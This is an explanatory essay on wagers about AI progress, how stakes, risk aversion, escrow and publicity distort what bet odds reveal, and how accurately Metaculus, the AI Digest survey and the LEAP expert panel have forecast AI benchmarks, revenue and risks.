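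The stakes rise with consumer prices. Without that adjustment, at 3% inflation, $40,000 would buy about a fifth less in early 2034 than in August 2026. Nobody has put money in escrow, where a third party would hold it until the result is known. The bet is "an honor commitment backed by reputation".

### Money in a richer world

Inflation indexing keeps the purchasing power of the stakes constant, but not how much the bettors would care about the money. If AI has made Americans far richer, an extra $40,000 may matter much less than it would today. Suppose a dollar is worth a fraction w as much to a bettor in the fast-growth world as in the ordinary one. Someone on MacAskill's side of the bet then breaks even when

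p × w × $40,000 = (1 − p) × $10,000, so p = 1/(1 + 4w).

If w is 1, break-even is the usual 20%. If money is worth half as much in the fast-growth world, the break-even probability rises to one third. Someone who thought explosive growth had a 30% chance would then turn down odds that look generous on paper. Moll's side also becomes more attractive, because he would pay the $40,000 in a world where he would miss it less. He could reasonably take the bet if he thought the chance of explosive growth was anywhere below one third.

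The effect can also go the other way. Someone who expects AI to take their job may need money more in the fast-growth world. If a dollar is worth twice as much to them there, they break even at 11%. If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 will go to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. The money's value to him therefore depends on how much good such a charity could still do once fast growth had begun.

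Matthew Barnett and Bryan Caplan tried to deal with this problem in 2023 by betting shares instead of dollars. Under the terms in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if gross world product rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Caplan stakes $2,000 and Barnett stakes $500, measured by how much of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, each sum would have bought on 27 July 2023. Caplan explained that if Barnett is right, $2,000 will be "a trivial sum" by 2043. If share prices are four times as high when Barnett wins as when Caplan wins, but a dollar is worth a quarter as much, the two effects cancel and the break-even probability is again 20%.

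Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, also at 4 to 1. That bet had the same deadline and growth threshold, but Barnett could also win if world energy consumption rose by 30%. He has fewer ways to beat Caplan than to beat Sanders, yet both bets imply a probability of 20%. The bettors seem to have chosen a round ratio that suited everyone, and it would be a mistake to read 20% as Barnett's estimate of either event's probability.

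Caplan's argument for his side also doesn't quite match the terms of the bet. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade, but Barnett needs only 30% growth in a year to win.

### Costs that keep people from betting

A change in the value of money moves the break-even point for both sides together. Other costs move the two sides' break-even points apart, so people whose beliefs fall between them don't bet. The table applies several of these effects to the growth bet's odds, using invented assumptions, not the real bettors' finances.

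| Assumption | Back fast growth if its chance is above | Bet against it if its chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Only expected money matters | 20% | 20% |
| A dollar is worth half as much if growth is fast | 33% | 33% |
| Each bettor is risk-averse and stakes half their wealth | 39% | 15% |
| The winner expects payment only 80% of the time | 24% | 17% |
| Stakes earn nothing for seven years, when they could have earned 5% a year | 28% | Never |

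Risk-averse people dislike a gamble even when they would break even on average. The figures in the table assume that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a bettor, so losing half of what they own hurts as much as doubling it would help. Risk aversion matters much more when a bettor stakes a larger share of their wealth. To find it worthwhile to bet $25,000 to win $100,000, someone with $1 million would need to think fast growth at least 21% likely, while someone with $50,000 would need to think it at least 39% likely.

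Locking up the stakes is worst for whoever bets against an unlikely event, because they have to put up a lot of money to win a little. Moll would have to set aside $40,000 to win $10,000. In seven years at 5%, $40,000 would grow to about $56,000, more than the whole $50,000 pot, so he would do better to invest the money even if he were certain to win.

Betting without escrow avoids this cost, but the winner has to trust the loser to pay. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025) relays the writer Sam Harris's claim that Elon Musk lost a bet with him about the number of COVID cases in the US and refused to pay. A promise backed by reputation is most reliable when the loser cares what observers think.

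Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor each put up $10,000 for their bet on the Turing test. Long Bets, which hosts the wager, collects the money from both sides at the start, so neither has to trust the other to pay. The winner only chooses which charity gets the money. Even stakes imply a probability of 50%, so the odds show only which result each man thought more likely in 2002. They are weak evidence even of that, because a donor who likes both charities loses little by backing the wrong side.

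That bet still has three years to run, and its odds have stayed fixed while opinion has changed. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance of winning. At that probability, anyone who took Kapor's side at even money would expect to lose 70 cents for every dollar staked.

### Ten to one on Marcus's tasks

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a bet with much more lopsided stakes. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore breaks even if his probability of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

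Marcus could have accepted these terms whether he thought Brundage had a 5% or an 85% chance of winning, since such generous odds could attract even someone who expected Brundage to win. The two men later added a note explaining, correctly, that the odds reflect Brundage's "strong confidence" and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

The odds are also weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they look. Both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake. The break-even point is still 91%, but Brundage would lose little by betting with less confidence than that. Suppose that he values a dollar given to Marcus's charity at 80 cents. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning would gain him $400. If he thought he had only an 80% chance of winning, he would expect to lose the equivalent of $480,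 a small loss in return for the attention that a public bet with Marcus brings. Both men say the purpose is to contribute to public discussion "through concrete predictions", not to make money.

Brundage's other statements are a better guide to his beliefs. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his 2025 prediction of "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". He gave no probability, but the prediction at least suggests that he took the bet because he expected to win.

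Eight out of ten is a demanding target. Marcus and Brundage say ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two require expert ability: writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. An AI that could do the six easier tasks would still have to do two of these four to reach eight.

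Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that Brundage had accepted terms too favorable to Marcus. Marcus often sounds as though he thinks modern AI is mostly hype, but the bet is about whether AI will reach the very top of several professions within three years. Alexander worried that AI could make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fail to write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. In that case, most of the optimists would have been surprised by how fast AI had advanced. The odds reflect beliefs about the specific achievements in the bet, and Marcus could be right about those even if he is wrong that AI is mostly hype.

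The bet's outcome also depends on the judges. Marcus and Brundage will choose a panel together, and the panel may take months to decide. It can count a task that no AI has attempted if it thinks an AI could have succeeded with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A bettor estimating the chance of winning therefore has to guess how the panel will use this discretion.

Marcus is ahead so far. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. At that estimate, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000 in donations to a charity he hadn't chosen. Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AI had solved no more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and perhaps none. Jessica Taylor checked separately and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension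 task.

AI has since become much better at mathematics. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 helps Brundage's case on the last two tasks. However, a mathematician worked on it with Claude, and the panel would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science. Brundage would still need AI to do most of the other tasks. Marcus still holds his position. Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026) reported that he told a technology summit in Dubai in early December that AGI would not arrive in 2027.

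### Publicity and hedging

People sometimes offer bets partly to get attention. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, issued their challenge in Fortune and accused Musk of having "misled the public" about AI. Such a challenge gets attention even if the other person never replies. A writer quoted on Astral Codex Ten acknowledged proposing a bet with Alexander to "get a little juice" after making the same points about AI many times. Someone who values the attention may offer odds less favorable to themselves than their beliefs would justify.

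Others bet as a hedge, to have money when they will need it most. The wager between Marcus Abramovitch and Remmelt Ellen on an AI market crash is a good example because both men also said what they believed. According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen wins $25,000 if there is a crash by the end of 2026 and pays $5,000 if there isn't, which implies a 16.7% probability of a crash. Ellen thought he had roughly a 25% chance of winning, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%. The odds alone would not have shown how far apart they were.

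Ellen later lowered his estimate to one in eight and acknowledged that he now expected to lose money on average. By his own figures, the bet had gone from an expected gain of $2,500 to an expected loss of $1,250. But he plans to give any winnings to someone who will organise communities against AI companies weakened by a crash. If a dollar is worth twice as much to him after a crash, he breaks even at a probability of 9%, so the bet is still worth making at one in eight.

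Under the bet's terms, a crash requires revenue to fall short at two or more of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business. The falls in Nvidia's and Oracle's share prices in autumn 2026 therefore do not affect the result. In early 2026 a commenter worked out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned too much for the bet's definition of a crash to be met. Abramovitch agreed, and said he had asked Ellen for payment.

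### Bets that the winner could not collect

The most extreme case of money losing its value is a bet that AI will kill everyone. The winner would be dead and unable to spend the money, so w is zero, and the formula for the growth bet gives a break-even probability of 100%. Longer odds don't help, because a million dollars would be as useless as forty thousand. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely therefore has no financial reason to accept an ordinary bet on it, and refusing one doesn't suggest they are insincere.

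Death affects less dramatic bets too. Barnett and Caplan agreed to call off their growth bet if either of them dies before it ends, so its odds don't reflect their beliefs about futures in which AI causes explosive economic growth and kills one of them before then.

Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided the problem in 2017 by having the optimist, Caplan, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had the use of the money before the world ended. Each man stands to gain or lose $100, so the implied probability of doom looks like 50%.

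But Caplan's payment is also a loan. Repaying $200 for $100 after 13 years is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, and anyone willing to borrow at that rate could take Yudkowsky's side without fearing AI. If Caplan could have earned 2% above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129, so he would expect to break even if he thought doom had a 35% chance.

Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will have the money in 2030, and a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save. Few people would lend a large sum on such terms, so the stakes stay small. The bet is also useful only to a pessimist who wants to spend more than they have, because anyone with savings can spend those before the world ends without owing Caplan anything.

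Barnett also paid in advance in his bet on Caplan's economics exams, but he did so to guarantee payment, and he expects to be alive to collect his winnings.

### The case for betting, and the reply

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that people should bet on disputed questions. A bold claim can win its author attention whether or not they believe it, but with a bet they lose money if they are wrong. Caplan sees betting as a cure for exaggeration, because people who are asked to name odds often retreat to a milder claim. Alex Tabarrok calls a bet a "tax on bullshit", but he doesn't think the tax applies to the growth bet. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he judged that both sides meant what they said and had a "genuine and important disagreement", in which he would side with Moll.

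The economist Noah Smith answered this argument in 2013 by saying that bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs. The bets on AI support his point. Ellen stood by a bet he expected to lose money on, Barnett accepted the same odds on two different events, and Marcus and Brundage warned readers not to draw the obvious conclusion from theirs.

These distortions don't all bias bets in the same direction, so some bets are much more informative than others. Risk aversion, locked-up money and doubts about payment keep people from betting unless they are more confident than the odds require, so anyone who bets despite them probably holds a stronger belief than the odds imply. Publicity and hedging, by contrast, can lead people to bet when their beliefs don't justify the odds.

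Publicity is a less likely motive for a bet as the stakes grow. Ho could lose $200,000 on the growth bet, which is a lot to pay for attention, so his stake is good evidence that he thinks explosive growth is unlikely. It doesn't prove that he puts the chance below 20%. If he would miss the money only half as much in a booming economy, he might take the bet even if he put the chance as high as one third. Barnett's $500 stake against Caplan is much weaker evidence of what he believes, because he could easily spend that much to make a point.

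The reply to enthusiasts for betting is strongest when they treat a refusal to bet as a sign of bluffing, because a person may refuse for any of the reasons above or because they object to a single clause. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, discusses "Freddie's bet", which Freddie wins only if every condition on a list holds on 14 February 2029. For instance, US unemployment must be no higher than 18%, GDP must be no more than 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category may have lost half its jobs. zeshen agreed with Freddie on everything except the last condition, because some categories are so small that one could easily shrink by half. Someone with those views would have good reason to refuse Freddie's side of the bet, despite sharing nearly all of his doubts about how much AI will change the economy by then.

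## How accurate have platforms and surveys been on AI questions?

Readers can only guess from a bet's odds what each side believes. Platforms and surveys ask people directly for their probabilities or estimates, often hundreds of people at a time, and anyone can later compare the crowd's forecast with the outcome.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's test scores, risks, revenue and public profile a year later. Epoch AI helped to analyse the 421 entries, including Ajeya Cotra's, which came third. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and the group was far from representative. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The group was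 therefore more likely than most to expect too much of AI.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that included the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
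| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench's tasks come from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld's are simple jobs on a computer, such as duplicating slides.)

The median forecasts were almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-bench, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but at that point it had the final score as 66.3%. Its later correction to 72.6% doubled the error. (It probably calculated the share of ranges that included the OSWorld score before making the correction.)

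The FrontierMath result also makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced o3, the model behind the jump to about 24%, while the survey was open. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was around 30% below the final score, and the median from those who answered afterwards was around 10% above it. The combined median was so accurate partly because these errors cancelled out. The starting point was also uncertain, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, gave o3 only about 19%.

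On Cybench, some people expected AI companies not to publish high scores, since a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others thought the tasks were hard and didn't extend the existing trend. On SWE-bench, forecasters reasoned that companies were training their models to do well on it and that scores usually rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it puzzling that scores weren't closer to 90%.

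Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. Part of the error came from the outdated starting figure that had also misled Cotra, which was based on OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion. That would have closed only 40% of the gap, because revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. Epoch AI also checked whether forecasters had confused annualised revenue with the total for the year. Of the 33 who explained their numbers, only two had clearly used the total, while nine had clearly used the annualised figure.

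By contrast, forecasters overestimated how much public concern would grow. Some expected job losses and safety worries to push the share of Americans who called technology the country's most important problem above 5%, but it barely moved. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters predict benchmark results more accurately because they have more good data to extrapolate.

Between a quarter and just over a third of the forecasters gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of including the answer. Averaged over the seven quantities, 77% of these ranges included the answer, which looks like good calibration. But everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes, so one surprise could make dozens of ranges miss at once, as happened with revenue.

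### Risks as OpenAI graded them

The survey also included four questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document in which the company rated the dangers of its own models as low, medium, high or critical. Forecasters gave the probability that each rating would rise by one level during 2025.

| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
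| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The average penalty on the three questions that counted is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. The weapons question accounts for most of the penalty. A model could reach "high" either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that novel threats would be hard for AI, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated how much AI would help beginners, and that help was enough for the question to resolve yes.

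OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, which left forecasters no rating to predict, so the organisers voided that question. The other three outcomes also depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own products, so they reflect the company's decisions as well as the dangers.

### Short and long timelines

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, the first group's mean accuracy score was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

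In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland wrote that the accurate benchmark forecasts "would naively indicate" that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the group's median date. The similar scores are a reason not to draw that conclusion. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they expect fast progress but think benchmarks are weak evidence about human-level AI. Someone with the second view could keep their timeline after a year of very high benchmark scores.

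Members of the AI Futures Project did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. These are only the staff who agreed to be named, so their results may not be typical of the organisation. Lifland stayed anonymous because he was deciding how to resolve and score the questions.

### Metaculus before ChatGPT

Metaculus has asked about AI for much longer, and most of its best-studied forecasts come from before ChatGPT. From December 2018 to December 2019, it ran a tournament with the AI Index, a project that tracks progress in the field. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that forecasters made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions, with an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had been resolved. This was a strong start, but many questions were still open.

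By July 2021, 64 questions about AI had resolved on the main site and a separate AI section, and the record looked weaker. Of these, 41 asked whether a development would happen by a given date. A quarter of the way through each question's life, the community predictions added up to about 17 expected events, but only 11 happened. If the probabilities had been right and the events independent, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. The events weren't independent, since one slowdown in research could delay many of them, so the evidence that forecasters expected too much is weaker than that figure suggests.

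The Brier score of 0.203 did not reveal the problem, because it was almost exactly what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect with those probabilities. This can happen because overestimates below 50% make the score better than the forecaster expects, while overestimates above 50% make it worse. Suppose someone says 30% for events that happen 20% of the time and 70% for equally many events that happen 60% of the time. They expect an average penalty of 0.21 on both groups but get 0.17 on the first and 0.25 on the second. The overall average is still 0.21, although every probability was ten points too high.

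On the 16 numerical questions, by contrast, the crowd was overconfident. Half of the answers should have fallen between its 25th and 75th percentiles, but only two did. Eight answers pointed to faster progress than expected and eight to slower progress, so the errors showed no consistent direction. Some misses had little to do with AI research. For example, cryptocurrency mining drove up the price of graphics chips and pushed one answer far outside the expected range.

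### The dispute over 0.207

In early 2023, Metaculus' track-record page listed a Brier score of 0.237 for the community prediction on AI questions, compared with 0.126 on questions of all kinds. A critic argued that this was close to chance. Metaculus replied in May that the figure covered only a small subset of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207, and the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

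Metaculus also ran a simulation to help interpret the Brier score of 0.207. It treated the average community prediction on each question as the true probability, then repeatedly drew random outcomes for all 64 questions and calculated the score. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. A score that high could therefore simply mean that many of the questions were close to coin flips.

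The simulation is good evidence that a Brier score of 0.207 doesn't prove poor calibration, but weaker evidence that the forecasts contained much information. A forecaster who said 50% every time would also pass the test if about half the events happened. Forecasts can also have the expected Brier score while erring consistently in one direction, as the 2021 questions show.

Comparing the scores with a baseline gives more direct evidence. A score of 0.207 is 17% of the way from the score for always forecasting 50% to a perfect score, and 0.182 is 27% of the way. Both are better than chance, but not by much. The choice of baseline also matters. In a set of AI questions similar to the one behind the 0.237, about 37% of the events happened. Forecasting 37% every time would have scored about 0.232, roughly the same as the crowd, though nobody could have known that percentage in advance.

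Metaculus did better on 88 numerical questions about AI. It scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which turns a numerical forecast into a series of yes-or-no forecasts ("will the answer be below 10?", "below 11?", and so on) and averages their Brier scores. A perfect score is 0. The community prediction scored 0.096, which is 44% lower than the 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range. But an even spread is easy to beat when the range includes values that nobody considers likely.

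The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.103 on these questions, slightly worse than the community prediction. In the comments, a Metaculus researcher explained that the community had been overconfident on the numerical questions it got most wrong, and that making its forecasts more extreme made this worse. The same adjustment had helped on yes-or-no AI questions, where the Metaculus Prediction did better than the community.

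AI may be harder to forecast than most subjects. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved prediction-market contracts across twelve domains and found that events given a p percent chance happened about p percent of the time. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the study also found systematic over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas. Markets that are well calibrated overall could therefore still be poorly calibrated on AI.

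### The AI Progress tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress with prize money and 111 questions. Forecasters had to predict outcomes from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

The forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI benchmark results were better than the Metaculus Prediction, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than predicted. Economic measures were also slightly lower than predicted, but chance could explain the difference. When forecasters overestimated, they tended to do so by a wide margin, with the true value more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th.

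The results suggest that AI was improving faster than expected, but they are weak evidence that it was having less effect on the world than expected. One of the computing questions was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, not AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on interest in a subject.

The tournament's forecasts beat an even spread over the allowed range about 70% of the time. This is better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecast sometimes loses to an even spread. With two dice, for example, a perfect forecast gives some of the 11 possible totals less than a one-in-eleven chance, and an even spread does better when one of those totals comes up. The perfect forecast therefore wins only two times in three. However, the tournament's average log score was only 0.70, on a scale where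 an even spread scores 0, compared with an average of 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus.

### The moment of scoring

Timing explains part of the gap between 0.70 and 2.17. Both averages used the last forecast before a question closed, and many tournament questions closed more than a year before the answer was known. On a typical Metaculus question, forecasters can keep updating until much closer to the event.

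A forecast's score can change a lot depending on when it is measured. Suppose a question is open for 100 days. The crowd gives the event a 60% chance for the first 80 days, then news makes it almost certain and the crowd gives it 95% for the last 20. If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.16 for the forecast a quarter of the way through and 0.0025 for the one at the close. Metaculus's 2023 analysis averages scores over time, weighting each forecast by how long it stood, which would give 0.13 in this example.

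Real scores follow the same pattern. For questions of all kinds that had resolved by mid-March 2023, the community prediction scored 0.126 when averaged over the time each question was open, but 0.092 at resolution. The site showed the second, more flattering figure by default, though it doesn't measure how good the forecasts were while there was still time to act on them.

This also limits comparisons between the studies of AI questions. The 0.203 from 2021 uses forecasts made a quarter of the way through, while the 0.207 from 2023 is an average over time, so the 2023 crowd had more information, on average, when it forecast.

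### Contests and expert panels

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised an early contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI benchmark scores for each of the next four years. They expected AI to reach about 13% on MATH, the set of competition problems on which Barnett also lost his bet, by the middle of 2022. It reached about 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, expecting a score of 57% when AI reached about 68%. But they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist pictures designed to fool them. A later review that the journalist Kelsey Piper helped to write concluded that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

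The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the largest regular survey of expert forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey, known as LEAP, which puts monthly questions to three groups: experts such as computer scientists and economists, superforecasters (people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments), and members of the public. The second round, on AI in science, had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

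Some of LEAP's forecasts already look too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Benjamin Todd compared several of them with actual events (Todd, 2026).

| Quantity | Typical LEAP forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
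| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3 h 6 min by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

The 32% and 23% figures were Todd's own forecasts and were higher than most. Even optimists underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60% by 2030, and AI was most of the way to that score four years early.

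The time horizon forecast went out of date while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November, it will go from three hours to eight in about five months.

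The largest errors were in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for solving such a problem was around 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another problem on the list, followed in November. The 60% forecast will get a respectable Brier penalty of 0.16, because the score doesn't depend on how early the event came, in this case 14 years before the deadline. Todd's own forecast, a 7% chance by the end of 2027, gets a penalty of 0.86.

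The panel may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses LEAP's forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on a particular benchmark, with median dates ranging from 2028 to 2033. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) recounts the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that benchmark. Those dates could still turn out to be right, since they were for beating superforecasters, not matching them.

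Todd's comparison has a weakness that also affected Metaculus' early questions. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low in July, if the quantity has already passed it, but it can't be proved too high until the year ends. Checking before the deadline therefore turns up too many underestimates. In the 2021 data, six of the seven resolved questions about when something would happen had resolved earlier than the crowd expected, largely because late events hadn't happened yet. Of the five questions that should have had at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, only two had resolved.

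Timing can't explain most of LEAP's misses, though. The question about work tasks had reached its deadline, and the gaps on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are far too large for timing to account for. Todd's own forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may also miss in the other direction.

One of LEAP's headline results can't be scored as a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the report described the result as the chance of "rapid" AI progress, but the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A respondent who was certain that progress would be slower, but expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid", should have answered 20%.

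### Errors that recur

| Kind of question | AI Progress tournament | 2025 survey | LEAP so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low | Mixed | Too low |
| Revenue and other economic measures | Slightly too high | Much too low | Too low |
| Attention from researchers or the public | Too high | Too high | No result |
| Large effects on GDP and jobs | No result | No result | About right |

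Forecasters' most persistent error has been underestimating benchmark scores. Steinhardt's forecasters did so on both language benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes an earlier tournament in which experts and superforecasters also guessed too low. The crowd that avoided this error in 2025 was unusually optimistic about AI, and even its median forecast was too low on two of the five benchmarks.

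Todd gives two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI's recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects two more points at each step will soon be far too low. Scores can't keep multiplying near the top of the scale, which may be why forecasters who expected SWE-bench to keep climbing overshot.

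More recently, crowds have underestimated AI companies' revenue for both 2025 and 2026, but the economic forecasts in the earlier tournament leaned slightly toward overestimates, though those questions covered more than AI companies' revenue. Forecasts of public and scientific attention were consistently too high, but the evidence for this is a single poll and some counts of papers.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with good records on AI earned them by predicting capabilities and have done worse on politics, the economy and culture. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and grow into agents, but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. The survey results only partly fit this pattern. LEAP's panelists were badly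 wrong about capabilities but have so far been right that GDP and employment would look fairly normal. However, predicting "no large effect yet" is much easier than predicting a benchmark score, because a wide range of outcomes would count as correct.

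## How many resolved predictions does it take to tell skill from luck?

Most people who forecast AI have short records. Habryka graded seven of Marcus's predictions, Cotra made ten forecasts about specific tasks, and most bets have a single outcome. With so few results, luck can easily give forecasters scores that don't match their skill.

### Unrelated questions

A calibrated forecaster who gives every event a 70% chance should expect an average Brier score of 0.21. Each prediction scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18. The standard deviation of the average over n unrelated questions, called its standard error, is 0.18/√n.

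Someone who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, which is 0.04 worse than the forecaster's expected score of 0.21. A common test of skill requires a gap of at least two standard errors, because luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The 0.04 gap reaches two standard errors at about 84 questions. Even then, the forecaster would pass only about half the time, because their actual score is as likely to be worse than 0.21 as better. They would need about 170 questions for an 80% chance of passing.

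Other comparisons need different numbers. If an event has a true chance of p, which the better forecaster reports, and a rival says b, the gap reaches two standard errors after

n = 16p(1 − p)/(p − b)²

questions. Halving the distance between the two forecasts quadruples the number. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works through the case of coin flips, where one forecaster knows the true 50% and the other is ten points off. It takes 400 questions to separate them, and after 100 the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead. In a simulation by Metaculus, *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, 100 questions revealed a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

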